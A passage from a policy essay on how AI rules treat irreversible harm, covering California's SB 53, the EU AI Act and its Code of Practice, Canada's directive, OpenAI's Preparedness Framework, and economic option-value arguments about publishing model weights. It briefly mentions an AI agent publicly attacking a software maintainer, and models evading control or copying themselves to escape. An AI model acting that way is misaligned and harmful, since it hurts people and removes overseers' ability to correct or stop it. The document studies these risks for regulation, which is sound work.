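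| Published weights later prove to help with a biological weapon (hypothetical) | Not until an attack causes mass casualties | Only if the developer could have foreseen it | Not until an attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 | Yes, if scientists had plausible grounds for concern |
| A $1.2 billion outage, repaired in a week (hypothetical) | Probably, if a model attacked on its own | Yes, if a model attacks on its own or evades control | Same condition, and lost business must count as property | Probably, as serious |
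| One attack kills 51 people, another kills 40 (hypothetical) | Both | Both | Only the first, unless the second also seriously injures at least 11 | Both |
| An engineered disease eradicates a wild species (hypothetical) | Very unlikely | No | No | Yes, as irreversible |
| Psychological harm or fake sexual images, very many people (real) | Unlikely | No | No | Probably |

### A stress test on ten incidents

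Gomez and colleagues collected their figures as part of a broader test of the rules for deciding which AI incidents deserve a government's attention. They drew on existing AI law and older reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation to build a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is and whether it is irreversible across borders. Some events, including the theft of model weights and a developer losing control of its model, go straight to the highest level regardless of the known harm.

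The researchers then applied the sequence to ten documented incidents. They asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

Five incidents warranted escalation: an AI-assisted espionage campaign, the Grok images, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and the seeding of chatbots' training data with propaganda. Two others led to a lesser alert. In one, researchers got into an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents; in the other, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The remaining three did not meet the criteria. One of them, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part.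 A precautionary approach might have kept that case open, though the accused already knew some toxicology and AI may have added little.

Their finding about confirmed harm matches the case of the stolen weights. Both the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reporting only after harm occurs, but a developer that sees a theft or a dangerous answer usually can't see what follows, because it happens on other people's computers or in their homes. The people who see the harm may not know that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and its result. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

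They note SB 53's exception for deception. They also quote the law as making weight theft reportable after property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower chapter. The reporting rule is narrower than they describe, which strengthens their criticism.

SB 53 uses the words "single incident" and has no provision for adding related events together. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, by contrast, require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. When Gomez and colleagues grouped the Grok images in this way, the group qualified for escalation, although each image alone would have scored too low. Combining incidents works less well for psychological harm from chatbots, which has no clear start or end. Treating that harm as an emergency could make the emergency permanent, so Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators watch its rate and respond when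 the rate rises abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. Doing the same for chatbots would require companies to agree on what to measure and to share the data, and neither has happened.

Ten incidents are too few to cover every kind of AI risk, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgement calls. They also tested their own criteria, and their conclusions about SB 53 come from comparing its text with the incidents, so the five escalations don't measure how many incidents California would have missed. The severity scores are also a weak point. The paper reports that the Grok images and the psychological harm both reached its "severe" level when the researchers assessed them as groups, but that neither reached it in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Those two escalations therefore seem to rest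 more on the researchers' judgement than on their scale.

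## Where do AI rules already mention irreversible harm?

AI rules in Europe and Canada already refer to irreversibility, as does OpenAI's safety policy. Some provisions impose a duty only if the harm is irreversible. Others make irreversibility one of several factors that an official or a company weighs. In California, it appears only in a warning in the working group's 2025 report, and SB 53 doesn't use the word.

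### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm. One of them, in Article 3(49)(b), is a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The disruption must be both serious and irreversible to qualify.

Suppose an AI system that balances a regional power grid makes a mistake, and 300,000 homes lose electricity for six days. Nobody is badly hurt, and engineers restart the grid without replacing anything. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, so the company that supplied the system doesn't have to report it under this clause. If the same mistake burns out a large transformer and the replacement takes two years to arrive, the company probably has to report it.

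Other parts of the definition close some of this gap. A single death would make the blackout a serious incident, because the Act has no minimum death toll. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires operators of essential services to report incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, such an incident also counts under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. The grid operator might therefore report the six-day blackout to the authorities, but the AI company wouldn't have to investigate or report its system's part in it.

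The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the same phrase to separate two levels of harm. It classes any disruption of critical infrastructure caused by an AI system as an "AI incident", and a serious and irreversible disruption as a "serious AI incident". The AI Act requires reports only at the higher level.

A provider that learns of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure has two days to report it, one of the Act's shortest deadlines. It has 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days if someone has died. The short deadline is surprising, because a regulator can do more about a disruption that is still getting worse than about one that nobody can undo. The best argument for it is probably that other operators may be running the same system.

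### How the Commission explains "irreversible"

The Act doesn't define "irreversible". In September 2025 the Commission published its draft guidance, which lists signs that a disruption is irreversible:

- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the disruption has destroyed specialised equipment that isn't readily available.
- It has contaminated water, soil or air.
- Essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore them.
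- It has permanently disabled a critical point, such as a rail junction or a power substation, and repair or replacement would take years.
- It has destroyed a satellite whose replacement would typically take years.

On this reading, "irreversible" mostly means slow to repair. That is sensible, because engineers can eventually replace almost any substation, so a literal test would cover very little. But the draft sets no cost limit, and only the last two signs, which mention years, come close to setting a time limit. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether losing a transformer that takes eleven months to replace is irreversible. The sign for contamination has no limit, so it might include smoke that soon clears.

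The $1.2 billion cloud outage described earlier could qualify under the sign for lost records if some of the records were essential and had no surviving backup, even though the shops reopened within a week. A leak of patient records isn't on the list, although nobody can make them secret again. The signs describe infrastructure that has stopped working, so they are little help with stolen model weights, which still work after the theft.

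The draft also says that a provider should submit an initial report if it can't yet tell by the two-day deadline whether a disruption is irreversible. This resolves doubt in favour of reporting, much as Preston's approach resolves it in favour of protection. It also means the authorities would hear about some disruptions while engineers were still trying to contain them.

Under the Act, harm to property or the environment only has to be serious, and the draft treats permanence as one factor in judging seriousness. For property, providers consider whether it can be restored, the cost of repair, its cultural significance and the effect on people's livelihoods. The draft adds that the damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, a tiny threshold compared with SB 53's $1 billion, although providers should also consider the scale of the harm. For the environment, the draft uses the factors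 in the EU's environmental crime directive, including how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

The draft guidance covers AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and expressly excludes the separate reporting duty on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so the draft is still a good clue to how the Commission understands the word for general-purpose models.

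The guidance still seems to be a draft as of December 2026, and the Commission could still change its list of signs. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until November 7, 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its summary *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. EU legislators then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In August 2026 Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft and gave the new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for the Act's main list of high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

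### Decisions that someone can take back

Two other articles of the AI Act ask whether people can reverse an AI system's decisions.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list. One criterion in Article 7(2) is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Suppose the Commission were considering software that landlords use to screen tenants. A landlord who wrongly rejects an applicant can reverse the decision while the home is still vacant, but not after someone else has moved in. The Commission would weigh this alongside other criteria, such as how many people the software affects and how much they depend on the result.

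The criterion also bars the Commission from treating an outcome as easily reversible if it harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the software rejected people because of their ethnicity, the Commission would have to treat the outcome as hard to reverse, even if every landlord apologised and offered a flat the next day. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether such harm can be undone, but the rule stretches the idea of irreversibility, since a sprained wrist is harm to health and soon heals. It is closer to a rule about non-compensable harm.

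Article 60 gives reversibility more force. Companies can test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A hospital could test software that suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor can ignore, but not software that injects a drug without anyone's approval. The rule sets no minimum size of harm, so the chance of one permanent mistake with one patient is enough to rule out the test.

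Irreversibility alone is enough to block a test under at least one existing AI rule. The rule is workable because it applies only to tests and before anything has happened, so the company loses little by waiting. It would be much harder to apply to the release of a general-purpose model, because people use such models for millions of purposes, some of which are bound to have permanent effects.

### The Code of Practice and stolen weights

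Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for the most advanced models, whose makers must assess "systemic risks". One feature of such risks is "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and lasting ones that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to remedy. This is one of the better definitions in any AI rule because it includes changes that could be reversed only with great difficulty, though it gives no figures for the effort, resources or time.

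However, the Code gives irreversibility little weight, listing it as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk rather than an essential one. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, that it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that the impact can spread at scale. The six contributing characteristics also include the speed at which the harm arrives and the possibility that it sets off other harms. A company considers the contributing characteristics when it decides whether a risk it has noticed is systemic.

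The Code treats four risks as systemic whatever their characteristics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Reversibility can therefore affect the classification only of other risks, such as an engineered disease that wipes out a species of frog. The Code includes harm to the environment and to "non-human welfare" in its examples of risks to consider, and the permanence of extinction would count in favour of treating the disease as a systemic risk. But the disease would also need to have a significant impact on the EU market, which the loss of one frog species probably wouldn't have.

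If a risk counts as systemic, the company faces stricter requirements than in California. It must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria it set itself in advance. The Code doesn't mention reversibility again at this stage, although a company could treat it as part of severity.

The Code also refers to the precautionary principle, but without Rio's condition of serious or irreversible damage. Signatories recognise that the principle is important where the scientific data don't allow a complete assessment, and accept that they should therefore consider current trends in AI development when identifying risks. This passage is in the recitals, which guide interpretation but don't add duties.

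Some of the Code's practical measures fit irreversible events better than its definition does. For example, it suggests widening access to a model gradually, such as by not publishing the weights at first. An environmental regulator might have chosen the same precaution for the published model that later proved to help with a biological weapon. The Code also requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft, but this requirement ends once they publish or securely delete the weights.

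A company that signs the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. Under the Code, a breach includes an intruder, or the model itself, gaining access to the weights in secure storage or transferring them out. In California, as described earlier, theft of the weights isn't reportable until it injures someone.

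The deadline for reporting irreversible damage to infrastructure is still two days, as in the Act. The Code therefore gives a company more time to report stolen model weights, which it may never get back, than a ruined electrical transformer, which engineers can replace in two years. Its drafters seem to have thought of theft as a security problem. Even so, the theft clause protects better against permanent loss, because a company can recognise a theft without having to judge whether the harm is reversible.

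After the first report, the company must update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", and must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has rectified the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the related risks. A theft often can't be rectified, so the company could treat the incident as resolved while the thieves still have their copy. Reporting has to end at some point, but the Code doesn't require anyone to check later whether the copy has surfaced.

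### Canada's four levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, grades decisions partly by whether their effects are reversible. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, and has no rules for companies that develop frontier models.

The directive has four impact levels. Level I decisions tend to have effects that are reversible and brief. Level II effects are likely to be reversible and short-term, Level III effects are difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual. The effects may be on people's rights, health or economic interests, or on the survival of an ecosystem. Refusing a fishing licence belongs near the bottom of the scale if the applicant can win an appeal the next week, and deporting someone to a country where he may be killed belongs at the top.

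The level determines the safeguards. Software can make the decision without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review, explanation to the person affected and approval by senior officials.

Departments determine the level with a questionnaire that scores dozens of answers, only one of which is about reversibility. An irreversible effect adds points but doesn't automatically put the system at Level IV. Suppose a program rejects late applications for a grant to attend a one-day festival. An applicant it wrongly rejects can't get the grant once the festival is over, so the effect is permanent, but the program would probably still be assigned one of the lower levels.

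This kind of points system avoids treating every permanent loss as a disaster, but it can also hide an important one, because low scores on other questions may offset it. Unlike developers under SB 53, Canadian officials at least have to answer an explicit question about reversibility every time.

### OpenAI's test for irremediable harm

Companies have also written irreversibility into their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines which dangerous capabilities the company tracks, meaning that it measures them in new models and prepares safeguards before they reach certain levels. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria, which have this structure:

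plausible **and** measurable **and** severe **and** net new **and** (instantaneous **or** irremediable)

OpenAI defines "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a threshold far above California's. Severe harm is "irremediable" if it becomes inevitable because no feasible measures can remedy it. An outcome is "net new" if nobody could cause it, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.

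Under this test, irremediable harm must also be very large, so the frog's extinction would fail. The last criterion excludes harm that is both slow and fixable, but fixable harm can meet it if it is instantaneous. For example, a cyberattack that froze payments across several countries and cost $300 billion within days could meet this criterion as instantaneous, even if banks later restored every account.

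OpenAI decided to track AI self-improvement, meaning models' ability to speed up AI research, partly because it thought a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities could have severe consequences and be "potentially irremediable". But it left models' ability to copy themselves and survive outside human control in a lower category for further research, because its account of how that could cause severe harm wasn't mature enough. An escaped model that nobody can find is one of the clearest examples of a permanent loss of control, so irreversibility did not outweigh doubts about the other criteria.

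In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticised the instantaneous-or-irremediable criterion, which he says Meta proposed first. It was the only technical reason he could find in the framework for leaving out persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs on a large scale. He accepts in principle that a company can wait to act if people can deal with a harm after it starts, but he objects that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun. If he's right, the problem is OpenAI's prediction about which harms are fixable. Any law that used the criterion would have the same problem, because someone has to make that prediction before the harm occurs. The EU's Code lists harmful manipulation by name as a systemic risk, so its inclusion doesn't depend on such a prediction.

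The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework still seems to be the latest. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model on September 1, according to *Path to Astra*.

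OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that the EU's Code calls for. Its definition of systemic risk includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, but it leaves out the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts and doesn't mention irreversibility. SB 53 binds a company to its published framework, so California can probably hold OpenAI to this document but not to the one with the irremediability criterion, which OpenAI can rewrite as it likes.

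### California's warning

The California working group's final report, which Governor Newsom received in June 2025, warned that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and, in some cases, "potentially irreversible harms". The legislature drew heavily on the report when it amended SB 53 that summer, but the law's findings and definitions do not use the word "irreversible". The findings refer instead to catastrophic risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

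The report has no legal force, although a court might read it to understand the purpose of SB 53. Suppose the Attorney General cited the report's warning about irreversible harm to argue that a theft of weights was a catastrophic risk that had already materialised. OpenAI's or Anthropic's lawyers would reply that the legislature knew of the warning and chose to count people and dollars instead, and they would probably win.

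The omission may not have been deliberate. SB 53's drafters were trying to satisfy companies that already found its definitions vague, and those companies could have objected to "irreversible" too. The word may also have seemed unnecessary, because the disasters legislators had in mind would kill people and so be irreversible anyway.

The table sorts the uses by their legal role.

| Rule | Role of irreversibility | Must the harm also be large or serious? | What depends on it |
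|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49)(b) | Condition | Yes | Whether a provider must report a disruption of infrastructure, within two days |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Condition: decisions must be reversible | No | Whether a company may test certain high-risk systems on real people |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Condition, unless the harm is instantaneous | Yes, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Which capabilities OpenAI tracks; company policy, not law |
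| EU AI Act, Article 7(2) | Factor | Weighed together | Whether the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list |
| Commission's draft guidance on property and the environment | Factor | It helps decide whether the harm is serious | Whether a provider must report the harm, within 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Factor, a contributing characteristic | Yes, a significant impact on the EU market | Whether a company must treat other risks as systemic |
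| Canada's directive | Factor | Weighed together | Whether a human must make the final decision |
| EU Code's recital on precaution | None; it refers to the principle without the word | No | How people interpret the Code |
| California Report on Frontier AI Policy | Warning | Not applicable | Nothing directly |

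## Does irreversibility matter beyond the size of the harm?

Legislators who already count deaths and dollars need a further reason to ask whether a harm can be undone. Economists argue that an irreversible decision also removes the chance to use what people learn later. Environmental ethicists argue that some losses are unique and money can't replace them. The economic argument suits published or stolen model weights, and the ethical one suits deaths and extinctions, though both have serious critics.

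### Learning too late

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the classic economic argument for giving irreversibility separate weight in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They imagined authorities who must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting, without yet knowing how much future visitors will value it. If the authorities keep the forest and visitors turn out not to care, they can sell the timber later, but if they clear it and visitors turn out to care a great deal, they learn this too late to act on it. The authorities should therefore count the loss of that later choice as a cost of logging. Claude Henry reached much the same result in the same year, and economists now call it the irreversibility effect.

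The argument holds even for someone with no aversion to risk, who is indifferent between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $20 or nothing. Keeping the forest is worth more because it leaves both options open, and later information will help the authorities choose the better one.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* quotes Fisher's later account, in which this extra value exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain about future costs and benefits, has some prospect of learning more over time, and has at least one irreversible alternative. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns whether people would learn anything by waiting.

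In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein compares precaution to buying an option. An investor might buy land with gold under it even though mining would cost too much today, because she can start digging if the cost falls. Similarly, he argues, when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to be able to prevent it later.

### Publishing or serving a model

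Suppose a developer must decide whether to publish a finished model's weights or serve the model through its own interface. The figures below are invented and measure benefit and harm to society over two years.

Publishing the model yields 10 a year, because anyone can adapt it, but nobody can undo the publication. Serving it yields 7 a year, and the developer can stop at any time. There is a 20 percent chance that the model proves dangerous, perhaps because it can help people make a pathogen. At the start of the second year, before any harm occurs, everyone learns whether it is dangerous. If it is dangerous and still available, it causes 60 of harm.

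Publishing now is worth:

10 + (0.8 × 10) + 0.2 × (10 − 60) = 8

If the developer serves the model in the first year but has to ignore the new information, it must fix its second-year plan in advance. Publishing in the second year would be worth −2 on average, and continuing to serve would be worth −5. The best plan is to withdraw the model, which is worth 0, so the total is 7.

If the developer can use the information, it publishes a safe model in the second year and withdraws a dangerous one. That is worth 7 + (0.8 × 10) = 15.

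| Plan | First year | Second year if safe (80%) | Second year if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −50 | 8 |
| Serve now, withdraw whatever happens | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Serve now, then publish if safe and withdraw if dangerous | 7 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

The difference of 8 between the last two plans is the quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive later. Publishing is worth 8 and serving is worth 7 if the developer ignores what it will learn. Taking that into account raises the value of serving to 15, which makes it the better choice.

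Now suppose the developer could delete every published copy at no cost. The chance of danger is still 20 percent, and a dangerous model would still cause 60 of harm if it stayed available. Publishing now and deleting the copies if the model proved dangerous would be worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) = 18, so it would beat serving first. The size and probability of the possible harm are the same as before, so size alone can't explain why the right decision changed. Publishing at once would still be better if deleting the copies cost less than 15.

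The option isn't always worth the 3 of benefit that the developer gives up by serving in the first year. If the chance of danger were only 5 percent, publishing now would be worth 17 and serving first 16.5. The two plans are equally good at 6 percent. A regulator using this reasoning would need at least a rough idea of the probability, which is often the hardest thing to know about a new model.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares two economic measures of the value of waiting: the quasi-option value and a measure from investment theory associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. The quasi-option value is what information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The investment measure is the gain from being able to postpone the decision at all. In the example, that gain is 7, the difference between 15 for the best plan with waiting and 8 for publishing at once. Adding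 the quasi-option value of 8 to the 15 would count the same information twice.

The simple result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it can fail, for example when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another. The simple result applies fairly well to deciding whether to publish model weights, because a file is either public or it isn't. It is a weaker guide to how many customers a developer should serve, or how quickly.

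### Losses that money cannot replace

Sunstein's ethical argument is about uniqueness. If a species of tiger dies out, people don't think any sum of money is equivalent to what they have lost. In an example he borrows from environmental philosophy, an artificial channel isn't an adequate substitute for a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origins and history.

He notes that something unique doesn't have infinite value, since people will pay only so much to protect a species and will take some precautions for their children but not others. Lawmakers still have to make trade-offs, and every trade-off implies a price. The ethical argument is therefore not an objection to SB 53 pairing a threshold of 50 casualties with one of $1 billion, but it is a reason not to treat the implied $20 million per person as the value of a life.

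American courts consider a related idea, irreparable harm, when they decide whether to halt a project temporarily. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to presume that environmental damage is always irreparable. But as *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* recounts, the Court also said that such damage is often permanent and that money can seldom remedy it adequately. If environmental injury is likely, the balance of harms will therefore usually favour an injunction.

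Sunstein's ethical argument adds little in the case of stolen weights. Few people value the secrecy of a file the way they value a species, and a large enough insurance payment might satisfy the developer. But the public loses an option, because nobody can now be sure of keeping the model away from people who would misuse it. The economic argument explains why that loss matters.

The economic argument is less useful for extinction. If biologists already knew everything worth knowing about a species of frog, and everyone knew how future generations would feel about it, keeping the frog alive would have no quasi-option value, because no new information would arrive. Its extinction would still be a loss that money couldn't replace. Sunstein's ethical argument explains why, but he acknowledges that it doesn't settle how much a regulator should spend to prevent the loss.

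### If every loss is irreversible

Sunstein remarks that every loss is in a sense irreversible, which is a problem for any law that uses the word. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, and so is every death. Judges could exclude trivial losses based on their size, but then size seems to be what matters.

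Sunstein partly accepts this. On one reading, he says, irreversibility "operates as a kind of amplifier", making a serious harm more serious. He compares this reading with the rule for preliminary injunctions, under which the harm must be serious as well as irreparable. On this reading, a precautionary principle for irreversible harm is part of a principle for significant or catastrophic harm.

The economic argument is narrower and avoids most of the problem, because it depends on whether anyone can still change the decision. The tennis player can work tomorrow. If a delivery robot kills a pedestrian, the death is permanent, but the company can take its other robots off the streets, so the decision to use them was reversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse that decision, even if nobody has been hurt. Under a law that considered only whether the harm is permanent,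 the robot would be the clearer case of irreversibility.

Every decision closes off some choices, but most of those choices are worth almost nothing because nobody is likely to want them back. The size of the harm therefore still matters in the economic argument. If the possible harm in the worked example were 20 instead of 60, publishing at once would be worth 16 and serving first 15, so the developer should publish, even though nobody could undo it. Sunstein similarly argues that an environmental change must be for the worse and reach a certain magnitude before its permanence justifies expensive precautions.

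Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, distinguishes effects that would fade if people stopped causing them from effects that people could undo by trying. Nobody can recall published weights, but the danger from some of them may fade. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software will be less useful to criminals once companies have fixed those flaws. A model that gives expert help with nerve agents will stay dangerous for much longer, because people will remain vulnerable to them. A statute could define irreversibility with a time limit and a cost limit, but harms just on either side of those limits would differ only slightly.

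### What waiting costs

Delaying a new model can cause permanent losses too. If the model could speed up work on a medicine, some patients may die during a year's delay. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, notes that the precautionary principle implies that it is better to regulate new technologies too much than too little, and that overregulation can do more harm to public health or welfare. Sunstein gives the example of climate policy, where countries that burn less coal and oil may rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own.

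Some American courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, but even they had to consider that an injunction could cause such damage too. They wouldn't stop the use of a logging road if that would keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest.

Delay may hurt the people least able to bear it. Sunstein points out that genetic engineering carries some irreversible risks but is likely to benefit poor countries most. Something similar may be true of open weights. A university in Dhaka can adapt a published model for Bengali without asking an American company for permission or paying it for each use.

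Counting the losses on both sides answers this objection, and the worked example can include them. Suppose a pandemic has begun and laboratories urgently need to adapt the model, so publishing is worth 20 in the first year instead of 10. Publishing at once is then worth 18, and serving first is still worth 15. The quasi-option value is still 8, but that is no longer enough to change the decision.

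Waiting unnecessarily is still the easier mistake to correct, because the developer can publish a year later and lose one year of extra benefit, whereas a developer who publishes a dangerous model can't undo it. But this assumes that the delay ends on time. A rule that requires developers to wait may be hard to repeal, and uncertainty about future rules can discourage inventors for years. Gans (2024), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of AI Adoption*, cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer useful implants, but some of the lost inventions might have helped patients.

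Developers may also find it harder to stop serving a model than the example assumes. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made a similar point in 1989 about a federal law requiring officials to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He wrote that people have an instinct not to tear down projects they have built, so a late study may not affect the decision. He therefore thought courts should weigh this risk when deciding whether to halt a project until the study is done.

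An AI company whose customers have built their businesses around a model will feel the same pressure. If the developer in the worked example always keeps serving a model that proves dangerous, serving first is worth only 4.4, which is less than publishing at once. Serving first is the better plan only if the chance that the developer withdraws a dangerous model is more than about one in three. The option to withdraw a model is valuable only if somebody will use it, which is an argument for giving someone other than the developer the power to order a shutdown. SB 53 does not do this.

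### Learning only through use

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance, and that how much it gains in other cases is an empirical question.

This objection can reverse the result of the worked example. If people can discover the danger only after outsiders have the weights and start adapting them, the developer learns nothing from a year of serving the model. Serving first is then worth 7, while publishing at once is worth 8.

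Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast companies should adopt AI, partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might be misused. They assumed that society learns about the risks over time and may find it hard to scale back once companies have adopted the technology. The best policy in their model is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, intuitively because a more productive technology is then also more dangerous.

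Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies don't adopt the technology at the best pace when they don't bear all the damage it does. The worked example has the same problem, because a developer who counted all the benefits and none of the 60 of harm would value publishing at 20 and serving first at no more than 17, so it would publish at once whatever the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that applying the same rule to every sector would help but usually wouldn't be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports their tentative proposal, a tax on machine learning together with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

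Gans shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, slower adoption delays the discovery of harms. This generally favours faster adoption, so that regulators can respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if companies can reverse it.

That last condition weakens Gans's argument as a case for open weights. A developer can serve a model to millions of people, see what goes wrong and stop, so much of the learning Gans values is possible without publishing the weights. His argument is a stronger objection to keeping a model in the laboratory until it seems safe.

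A developer can't learn everything about a model by serving it, though. Outsiders with the weights can remove the safeguards and retrain the model in ways the developer never considered. The developer can remove the safeguards from its own copy and test what the model will do, but it has fewer people and ideas than the rest of the world.

Suppose a year of serving and testing would never raise a false alarm but might miss a real danger. With the figures in the worked example, serving first is then better than publishing at once if the tests would reveal the danger in more than 30 percent of the cases where it exists. If they would reveal it in half of those cases, serving first is worth 10 and publishing at once is worth 8.

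Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows how quickly regulators learn about real models. That speed probably differs by danger. Biologists can test whether a model gives accurate help with a pathogen before anyone releases the pathogen. It is much harder to test in advance how a chatbot will affect lonely people who talk to it every night for a year.

### Whether a death toll is enough

A sceptic can accept the economics and still say that AI law needs only the right harm threshold. Mass death is irreversible, so a law that counts deaths already covers the worst irreversible harms. Adding "irreversible" to SB 53 would make no difference for an attack that kills 51 people, because that already meets the law's death threshold.

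The worked example partly supports this view. If the possible harm is above 65, publishing at once is worse even than serving the model for a year and withdrawing it without learning anything, so a regulator would reach the right answer from the size and probability of the harm alone. If the harm is below 25, the developer should publish at once despite the irreversibility. The prospect of learning something changes the decision only between 25 and 65. A sceptic could say that frontier AI law is concerned with disasters far above that range, and would be right about a model that had a 20 percent chance of killing millions.

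The sceptic can also restate the argument about publishing without the word "irreversible". In the original example, publishing at once carries a 20 percent chance of a harm of 60, so the expected harm is 12. Serving first carries an expected harm of zero, because the developer withdraws a dangerous model in time. A regulator who forecast both plans accurately would see the difference. Irreversibility matters here because it makes harm more likely, which a good risk assessment would already take into account.

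Unlike that forecast, SB 53's threshold has no figure for likelihood. If a model could help someone kill more than 50 people, the risk can count as catastrophic whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. The definition doesn't account for the developer's ability to shut off a hosted model but not to recall published weights. A company could consider this difference in its own framework, but the law doesn't require it to.

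Lowering California's casualty threshold, even to one, wouldn't solve this, because stolen weights that nobody has used have killed no one. The developer may lose control of the model months before the first death, and after that, better security can no longer prevent the theft. A count of casualties starts too late to identify the moment control was lost. A forecast of casualties could identify it, but only if the forecaster considered whether anyone could get the weights back.

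Extinction is a separate problem because the thresholds leave it out. Legislators could add a dollar value for each species to the property damage, but a frog with no market price would reach $1 billion only if they had already decided that its extinction was important enough to count. They could write that decision directly into the law instead.

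## How could an irreversibility trigger be written?

If a legislature added the word "irreversible" to SB 53 without defining it, the courts would have to decide who must be unable to undo the harm, how quickly, at what cost, and what counts as undoing it. Two proposals from 2026 address some of these questions. Neither is ready to go into a statute, but a drafter could borrow parts of both.

### What the definition has to settle

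One possible clause uses the time and cost limits from the adapted environmental test:

> Damage is irreversible if nobody, using methods that exist when it happens, could restore the affected people, property or environment to a functionally equivalent state within ten years for less than $1 billion.

Suppose a model's cyberattack wipes a small county's land registry. The county has two computer technicians and can't rebuild it, but the state could do so from paper deeds in a year. The damage would be irreversible under a trigger that covers whatever the county can't repair, but not under one that covers only what nobody can repair. The state might also be able to rebuild the registry but refuse to pay. A drafter worried about that could base the trigger on whether somebody has committed to the repair.

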